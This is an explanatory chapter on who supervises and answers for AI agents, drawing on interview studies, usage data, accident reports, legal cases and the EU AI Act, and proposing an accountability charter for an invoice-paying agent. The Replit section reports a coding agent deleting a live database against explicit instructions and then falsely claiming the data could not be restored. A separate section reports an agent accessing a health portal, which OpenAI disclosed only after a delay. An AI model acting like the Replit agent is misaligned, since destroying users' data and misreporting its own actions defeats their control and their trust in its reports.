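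### Three roles and the accountability-authority asymmetry

At Google, people argued about how much authority an agent should have over their work. In some workplaces, software already has that authority, while people remain responsible for explaining the results. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers about systems they had used for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance, and five in what the researchers call management, a group that included two crew members at a chain. Each showed the interviewer how they used the system at work.

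The researchers found that the AI occupied three roles.

| Role of the AI | Example | Who decides | Who has to answer | What workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software flags a possible problem on a scan | The radiologist | The radiologist | To know when the software may be unreliable |
| Arbiter | Software refuses a loan | The software | The banker, to the customer | Reasons and possible next steps to pass on |
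| Manager | Software assigns staff to work stations | The software, unless someone objects | The worker who departs from the assignment | A way to see and challenge repeated patterns |

Lee and colleagues treat accountability-authority asymmetry, the gap between what people must answer for and what they can control, as a matter of degree. Heavy responsibility alone does not create it. The asymmetry is greater for a banker who must justify a refusal that she did not choose, may not understand and usually cannot change than for a radiologist who must answer for a missed tumour but can overrule the software.

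One banker explained that when the system turns customers down, they ask the person sitting in front of them why. Another had two customers who were friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and the banker could only apologize. Two others had seen bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters, but the software gave them little opportunity to record such circumstances or change the result.

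An explanation would only partly solve this problem. If the banker learns that the software counted a bankruptcy against the customer, she can give a better answer, but she still cannot correct a decision she thinks is wrong. To remove the asymmetry, the bank would have to let her send the case to someone who can change the decision, or tell customers that the bank, not the banker, is responsible for it. The explanation would also have to suit the customer. In another part of the same sessions, finance workers designed explanations that told customers which changes would lead to a different result.

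The asymmetry is less obvious when the AI acts as a manager, because workers may have a formal right to disagree. A recruiting director said that the AI's recommendation had become the starting point, and that anyone who chose something else had to defend the choice to the team. Following the recommendation required no defence. If the invoice company asked the clerk to justify in writing each payment she stopped, but not those she approved, it would discourage her from using her formal authority.

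At a fast-paced workplace where software assigns tasks, a crew member wondered why one colleague was always at the bar. The question is about how the software distributes desirable work over several weeks, so explaining a single day's assignment would not answer it. The crew member also missed talking to managers and other workers, since they now had less reason to discuss who should do what.

The study has too few participants to show how common these arrangements are. Each role also came almost entirely from one field, so Lee and colleagues could not separate the effect of the role from that of the work. Bankers may want explanations to give customers simply because they deal with customers. A more informative study would compare hospitals where software advises doctors with hospitals where it makes a binding decision.

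Most of the systems were also not agents that plan and use tools. They included programs for clinical advice, loan assessment and scheduling, and the researchers' definition covered simple rules as well as machine learning. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how organizations divide authority and responsibility than of what current AI models can do. An invoice agent could have any of the three roles, depending on whether it suggests payments, refuses them, or sets the clerk's schedule.

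### Two meanings of human control

People who agree that humans should control an agent may still want different things. Shi and DiFranzo compared discussions in two communities on Reddit, a website of user forums. One community discussed OpenClaw, software that people can run on their own machines to carry out tasks, and the other discussed Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans mainly watch. The study covers about the first week of discussion, from 30 January 2026, when both communities became active, to 6 February.

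According to Shi and DiFranzo, OpenClaw users wanted to limit what an agent could do, and they discussed permissions, running costs, and how to recover from failures. People discussing Moltbook were more concerned with who was really speaking, whether an agent was credible, and who was responsible for what it wrote. The invoice company could face both concerns. Its finance manager may think of human control as a payment limit, but a supplier who receives an email from the agent may want to know whether a person wrote it, which a payment limit doesn't address.

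The distinction is useful, but the numbers supporting it are less convincing. Shi and DiFranzo ran topic modelling on 698 threads, using software to group words that tend to occur together. They chose three topics for the main comparison, and one analyst then gave each a theme.

| Theme assigned to the topic | OpenClaw threads | Moltbook threads |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and oversight | 55% | 20% |
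| Delegating and using tasks | 35% | 1% |
| Reliability and risks of execution | 11% | 79% |

These shares do not fit well with the interpretation that Moltbook's community mostly cares about identity and trust, because 79% of its threads fall under reliability and execution. The top ten words for each topic also give little support to the topic names. They include "use", "help", "thanks", "agent", "people" and "post", but not "control", "approval" or "responsibility".

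The terms in the comparison also include "openclaw" and "moltbook", so part of the large difference between the communities may only reflect people mentioning the product their forum is about. Shi and DiFranzo also found a clear difference when they grouped the texts by another method. This supports the claim that the two communities talked about different things, but it does not show that they disagreed about human control. To test for disagreement, several people could independently read every passage about control and record what its writer wanted to restrict. Until someone does this, the study is a reasonable source of hypotheses.

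### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Usage records can cover far more people than interviews can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including those in Claude Code, its agent for writing software. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before running commands or modifying files, but users can turn on automatic approval.

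They do this more as they gain experience, but they also interrupt more. Blockchain News reports these figures from the study:

| Users | Sessions with full automatic approval | Turns that the user interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| New | About 20% | About 5% |
| Experienced | More than 40% | About 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in how people supervise, in which new users tend to review each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when they see a need. This is plausible, because a user who must approve every action can refuse one without interrupting. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the same data as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions are defensible, because the rise is only four percentage points but is also an 80% increase.

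Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent longer tasks, which leaves more time in each turn for something to go wrong. If their turns were nearly twice as long, the share of turns interrupted would rise from 5% to 9% even if users were no more likely to interrupt in any given minute. Anthropic also acknowledges that some of the growth in automatic approval may come from users changing the default settings to suit preferences they already had.

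Experienced users are also an unusual group. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time must have averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or had little use for it would have dropped out before then. The records therefore do not show that an ordinary clerk would start using automatic approval after a few months with an agent.

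Neither measure shows whether people supervise well. An approval may follow careful reading or a reflexive click, and in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's engineers acknowledge that frequent requests cause approval fatigue. An interruption shows that the user did something, but not whether the agent had made a mistake. Suppose two clerks each watch an agent make 100 payments, nine of them wrong:

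| | First clerk | Second clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments stopped | 8 | 1 |
| Right payments stopped | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong payments missed | 1 | 8 |
| Interruptions in the record | 9 | 9 |

Both clerks have a recorded interruption rate of 9%, although the first is an excellent reviewer and the second does more harm than good. To tell them apart, the company would need to know which payments were wrong, as researchers do in controlled tests of correction.

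Anthropic also argues that users give its models less freedom than the models can handle. The Decoder reports that the company supports this with an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours. But that estimate assumes a 50% success rate. An agent that fails half of these tasks may still be useful, but someone has to check its work to find the failures. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has an interest in people using them with fewer restrictions.

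### Review under rising output

Even a willing reviewer may have too much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues traditionally review before adding it.

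The average active developer produced 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning one with a written comment, fell from 39% to 21%. These percentages understate the change because the total was growing. Assuming that they and the growth figure have the same starting point, this is what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to have:

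| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number approved without comment nearly tripled, and the number that received no human review grew about ninefold. Automated reviewers made up for much of the missing human review, and their share of coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

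The company did not see a matching rise in obvious failures. The share of changes that developers later reversed remained stable, and bug fixes did not become noticeably more common after AI-written changes. This might mean that the code was good, that automated review worked, that much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or that people had not yet found the errors. He, Agarwal and colleagues caution that reversals do not capture every defect, service failure or future maintenance problem.

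A silent approval is also hard to interpret, because a reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who never opens it. People did not single out AI-written changes for less attention. When the researchers compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to receive human review. They also attracted slightly more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to completion.

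This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and unusually enthusiastic leadership, so other firms may see a smaller rise in output. Nonetheless, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a related pattern in public AI projects from 224 organizations. Compared with early 2024, human reviewers by June 2026 wrote 36% as many comments per line of code where there were traces of AI use, and 46% as many where there were none. Regular contributors were also submitting typically almost three times as much code, so reviewers may have been overwhelmed rather than careless.

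Lee and colleagues assign authority to whoever makes the final decision. By that standard, a reviewer with 146 silent approvals has considerable authority, but she may have no time to use it. If the invoice agent let the company process 600 bills a week and the clerk still had to approve each one, the asymmetry would grow even if her formal permissions stayed the same.

### Interventions in OpenAI's research

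In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune reports that people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI also disclosed that, over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

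This suggests that OpenAI's researchers were not simply handing over half a day's work and collecting the result. But the figure covers only successful tasks, so it does not show whether the interventions helped. Suppose that 60 of 100 tasks succeed and that people intervened in 33 of the 60. What this says about intervention depends on the 40 failures:

| Failed tasks with an intervention | Success rate with intervention | Success rate without |
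|---|---|---|
| 5 of 40 | 87% | 44% |
| 35 of 40 | 49% | 84% |

Both rows are consistent with "more than half". Interventions are associated with success in the first row and failure in the second. The second pattern may arise because people step in mainly when a task is already in trouble. Even the complete figures would not prove that intervening caused success or failure, since people choose when to intervene.

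The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes that OpenAI's charts of success rates leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The category "at least one intervention" also groups a researcher who answered one question with one who rewrote the experiment. OpenAI warned that its usage data "can be hard to interpret", as Gear Live (2026) reports. The intervention figure still indicates a limit on what the agents did alone, but it does not measure how well people supervised them.

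### Combining interviews and records

Team Agent's reply to a request for help would look like a success in most records, because the agent answered promptly and nobody wrote anything further. Only the person who had asked could explain that colleagues had stayed silent because of the reply. The link to the unfinished poster would look equally harmless, since the agent had answered a relevant question with the right file.

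Interviews have the opposite weakness. A participant at Google speculated that the team had been using its chat less since the agent arrived, but Qadri and colleagues did not check this. The agent's conversations with people contained more than 41,000 messages, including its own, and comparing them with earlier chat activity might have settled the question. Reviewers at the software company could probably have told an interviewer that they were busy, but few would have known that their approvals without comment had doubled while their written comments stayed at about three a month.

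A better study would use the records to choose what to ask about. Researchers could randomly sample times when a user interrupted an agent and times when she let it continue. A second person with access to the correct results would judge whether the agent had been wrong, and the user would explain what she had noticed. The sample would need to include uninterrupted work, because otherwise it would contain none of the errors she missed.

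This would still not show whether people understand the work they have approved. Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can intervene repeatedly in response to failures without understanding the code that causes them. They propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors select a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the team cannot explain it, it has to stop the affected work until it can. The audits resemble oral examinations, held at short notice to make cramming difficult.

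No AI laboratory has yet tried these audits, so their cost and accuracy are unknown. Bodkin and colleagues designed them for the most advanced AI research and doubt the audits would scale easily to other work. A much simpler version might suit the invoice desk. Every Friday, the finance manager could pick five payments at random, plus any sent to a changed account, and ask the clerk what she checked before approving them.

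## Incident reports and the law on who answers for an agent

A Friday audit can show whether the clerk understood the payments she approved, but not who should answer for a wrong one. Some philosophers worry that nobody may deserve the blame for what a machine does, while researchers who study accidents worry that the blame will fall on whoever was nearest.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine is therefore responsible for the results if it works as the manufacturer specified, because the manual told her what to expect. Otherwise, the manufacturer is responsible.

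A machine that learns while in use does not fit this division. Matthias imagines an office elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing him to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since delivery, and nobody in the building had chosen this behavior. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it justly. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

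He also rejects having an expert verify every result from a diagnostic machine, because nobody would need the machine if there were enough experts to do so. This is less of a problem at the invoice desk, where the clerk can check the few bills that matter most.

The argument is stronger for single actions than for kinds of action. The invoice company can't predict which bill its agent will misread in March, but it can predict that the agent will misread some. It also decides how much money each mistake can cost. Matthias partly concedes this when he notes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. He also treats moral and legal responsibility together, although the law can make a company pay without finding that any individual deserves blame.

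Philosophers have since described other gaps. In one, nobody involved sees it as their job to prevent a failure, as happened with the account numbers at the invoice desk.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over it, and that this protects the technology's reputation.

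One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps, which made the accident worse, and early headlines blamed human error. But the operators made bad decisions partly because they lacked good information. A relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters that set off the accident.

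Rules can create a moral crumple zone before anything goes wrong. Elish explains that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and its autopilot disconnected. The confused pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors, but this aircraft still had them. Because the autopilot had met its standard, the crew was the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

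Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. Reporters blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also didn't become public until almost two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the cause.

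Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how often operators take undeserved blame. She also focuses more on public opinion than on legal liability. Still, the loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues are consistent with her idea, since participants held people more responsible when their partner was an AI.

### Meaningful human control

The debate over autonomous weapons produced another approach, meaningful human control. In 2018, two philosophers proposed that a system is under such control only if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

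Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and would still respond to them if the circumstances were different. A system can fail this condition and still give good results. A well-known image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. An invoice agent could likewise get every payment right for a year by matching amounts to purchase orders, yet fail to track the company's reason for paying, which is that the company owes money to a particular supplier. The fraudster's invoice would reveal this failure, as a photograph of a husky in the snow would reveal the classifier's.

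Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. Similarly, we may trace responsibility for a payment at four o'clock back to a rule the finance manager approved in January.

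One person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume its commanders are responsible for using it properly, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group then has only half of the necessary understanding. The tracking and tracing conditions help locate such failures, but they don't specify how reliably a system must respond to human reasons, and people can disagree about whose reasons it should follow.

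### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes failures by both the car and the operator.

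The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the system ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

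The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take control. After that second, it would still not brake hard if braking could only soften the impact. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking because of possible radar interference.

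The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that could prevent the crash.

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks and overseeing its operators poorly, and by doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention in people who watch a reliable machine. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as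 contributing factors.

The criminal case had a much narrower result. The law firm Jones Day (2019) reports that an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and did not explain the decision further. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (Shepardson, 2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber did settle with Herzberg's family and end its testing in Arizona, according to Meyer (2019).

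*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when such a system fails. The question is fair, but it only partly fits this case, because an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to respond. This operator had placed her phone in the center console at the start of the trip, so her inattention was not simply the result of long monitoring. She had more control than Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone suggests.

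The case still resembles a moral crumple zone, because many decisions contributed to the death but only one person faced criminal punishment. An accident investigation and a prosecution have different purposes, so different conclusions are not automatically unfair. But without an explanation of why Uber was not liable, the public cannot judge whether the prosecutor had a good reason for reaching a different conclusion.

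There is no responsibility gap here in Matthias's sense. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, installed cameras that monitor attention in real time, and let the system brake to soften an impact. It could have taken at least some of these steps earlier. Tracing is less clear. Uber had no dedicated safety manager and gave the job to its head of operations, who lacked safety management experience. The engineers relied on operators to pay attention, but nobody regularly checked that they did.

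### Air Canada, Replit and OpenAI

The failures in the other three cases involved software that answered questions or acted on computer systems. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot, not an agent. Jake Moffatt wanted to fly after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. He bought one, but the airline refused the reduction because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

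Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning leaves no responsibility gap. The tribunal only had to find that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and did not need to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer.

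In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit, a software company. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it not to make any further changes without permission. It then falsely reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologized, promised a refund, and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

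The agent failed to track the most important reason in the situation, Lemkin's instruction to change nothing. The instruction was only text, and the agent could ignore it because it still had permission to delete the data. If the invoice company tells its agent in a prompt never to pay into a new account, it should also configure the payment system to refuse such payments.

The fourth case is mainly about notification. In 2026, OpenAI delayed disclosing that one of its agents had accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Until the developer reports such access, the organization that runs the portal may not know to close an account, search its logs or warn people. Data-breach laws may not solve this problem, because they commonly place the main duty to notify on the organization that holds the data.

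| Case | Who had authority | Who could intervene | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Uber set the braking rules and staffing; the operator could take control | Uber in the months before; the operator in the last seconds | The operator in criminal court; Uber through a settlement |
| Air Canada | The airline | The airline, by testing or withdrawing the chatbot | The airline, in damages |
| Replit | Replit designed the agent's access; Lemkin gave it instructions | Replit beforehand; Lemkin only before the deletion ran | Replit, through an apology, a refund and changes to its product |
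| OpenAI | OpenAI, as the agent's developer | OpenAI; the portal's operator once it knew | OpenAI, after a delay |

Moffatt and Lemkin were the people closest to the failures, but as customers they could complain about a company's product. The Uber operator was an employee, and someone had died. Four well-known cases cannot establish a pattern, but an accounts clerk, as an employee, is in a position closer to the operator's than to Lemkin's.

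### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, assigns its human oversight duties to organizations. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Articles 14 and 26 cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

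- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

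Neither article gives the overseer a separate legal duty. This offers some protection against the moral crumple zone, because a company cannot satisfy the law just by putting someone's name beside an approval button. But the articles set no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee and no minimum time for each. A clerk could be trained and authorized to reverse any payment and still have only four seconds to review it. A regulator might consider this inadequate support, but the articles leave that question open.

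The duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

An agent that only matches and pays suppliers' invoices is probably not high-risk, so Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to it. That could change if the company also used it to evaluate the clerk's performance or assign her work according to her behaviour. The bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed worked in the United States, but software that refused loans to individuals in the EU would generally fall under these rules. Even if its agent is not high-risk, the invoice company still has to pay its suppliers, and it can use the two articles as a checklist.

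### Whether the law needs teammates

None of these legal rules depends on whether an AI is a teammate. The EU AI Act refers to providers, deployers and the people they assign to oversight. The tribunal in *Moffatt* asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care. Elish notes that American aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does.

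Calling an agent a teammate cannot transfer legal responsibility to it. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* warns that calling an agent a colleague can suggest that it has its own responsibility, while calling it an ordinary tool can hide its ability to act across several systems. A contract or court can avoid both words by stating what the agent was allowed to do and who allowed it.

Teaming is more useful to the law as a way of arranging work, although the law doesn't need the term. Whether the clerk acted carefully depends partly on whether she could see the new account number, understand it and stop the payment. But the law may accept much less than teaming. Article 14 allows a person to oversee a system without taking part in its work, so a company could comply with an employee who mostly watches, the arrangement Bainbridge criticized.

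### An accountability assignment for the invoice agent

In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose that small and medium-sized companies give every agent a business owner, a technical owner, defined permissions, a record of its actions, rules for escalation and a way to shut it down. A one-page charter would state what the agent may and may not do. They synthesize other people's work and have not tested these controls in a company. At the invoice desk, such a charter might contain the following.

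| Element | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Named owner | The finance manager owns the payment rules. The colleague who configures the agent is the technical owner and answers for making the software follow them. |
| Limits of authority | The agent may match any invoice and pay less than €10,000 into an account the company has already verified. It may not change a supplier's bank details or release a held payment. |
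| Power to stop | The clerk may stop any payment before four o'clock, or pause the whole agent, without asking first. Either owner may withdraw its login. Only the finance manager may restart it. |
| Records | The log shows the rule that applied, who approved it, the version of the model, what the clerk saw, and what she decided. Neither the clerk nor the owners can edit it. |
| Escalation | The agent sends a changed account to the clerk. If she cannot verify it by half past three, the payment stays on hold and the finance manager or a named deputy decides what to do. |

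The finance manager is the owner because she can change the rules. A software executive quoted by ITPro says accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". ITPro also recommends a separate check on changes of bank details, outside the agent's control. In this assignment, the clerk calls the supplier and the payment system enforces the hold, so the agent cannot bypass either step.

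Koch and Wellbrock add that an agent should have its own login and not share an employee's. Otherwise the log might list the agent's payment as the clerk's. They also advise companies not to start with autonomous high-value payments, so the company might begin with a limit well below €10,000.

The escalation path has to cover mistakes that have already happened. If money has gone to the wrong account, whoever notices should call the bank immediately and then tell the finance manager, who informs the supplier. If the agent has entered another organization's system without permission, the finance manager should tell that organization the same day, even if the internal investigation isn't finished.

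The company can test the assignment by imagining that the €9,400 has gone to the fraudster and asking who would answer for each possible cause.

| Cause | Who answers within the company |
|---|---|
| The rules allowed payment into changed accounts | The finance manager |
| The rules required a hold, but a software update disabled it and nobody tested it | The technical owner |
| The clerk recorded a telephone call that she never made | The clerk |
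| The clerk had 150 held payments to check in an hour | The finance manager, or whoever refused a request for more staff |

In all four cases, the company bears the loss and is liable to the supplier. It may have a claim against the agent's vendor if the software was defective, but it cannot make the supplier wait until that dispute is over.

The finance manager also needs to know whether the clerk's checks work. The manager could occasionally add test invoices with known errors to the queue, with the transfer blocked, and see how many the clerk catches. If the clerk misses many, the manager should first examine how much time and information she had. The manager would learn more from this test than from the clerk's approval rate. An executive quoted in ITPro suspects a rubber stamp when people approve 99% of an AI's proposals, but a perfect reviewer of an agent that is right 99.5% of the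 time would approve 99.5% of its proposals.

### Whether the named owner becomes a scapegoat

Naming an owner for an agent can put the blame on the wrong person, which is the problem it is meant to solve. A company might make a junior employee the owner, refuse her requests for better controls, and then blame her when money disappears. The Wharton survey suggests this risk is real, since some business leaders would blame the employee using the agent.

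Formal authority does not by itself protect people from having to answer for what they cannot control. The pilot in command of an aircraft has final authority under American law, yet Elish argues that responsibility has remained with pilots while automation has taken over much of the control. An agent's owner has the same problem if she is allowed to stop the agent but cannot understand its records, or if she loses her bonus whenever she stops it. She faces an accountability-authority asymmetry even though the charter says she is in charge.

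The invoice company can reduce the risk by letting the owner refuse the role if she lacks the budget, information or staff to do it properly. It should also record her requests and the replies. If she asks for a second clerk in May and the finance director refuses, the director should answer for a mistake caused by overwork in June. The owner should answer for her decisions about the process, not for every wrong payment. Nobody should lose pay for stopping the agent in good faith.

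These measures would have helped at Uber only if someone had acted on them. A named owner of operator safety, with the power to suspend testing, could have insisted on a second operator or regular reviews of the recordings. The head of operations was already responsible for safety, so naming someone would not have been enough by itself. Better records of who had decided to remove the second operator, and why, would also have shown investigators where to look. But an internal assignment of responsibility does not bind a prosecutor or a newspaper. Even if the clerk's company writes her limited role into its charter, people outside may blame her because she was the last person to handle the payment.

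Leaving the owner unnamed would not protect the invoice clerk either. When nobody owns the process, investigators start with the person named in the log, who in this case is the clerk. A written assignment made before the failure at least gives her evidence of what she was allowed to decide and who decided the rest.
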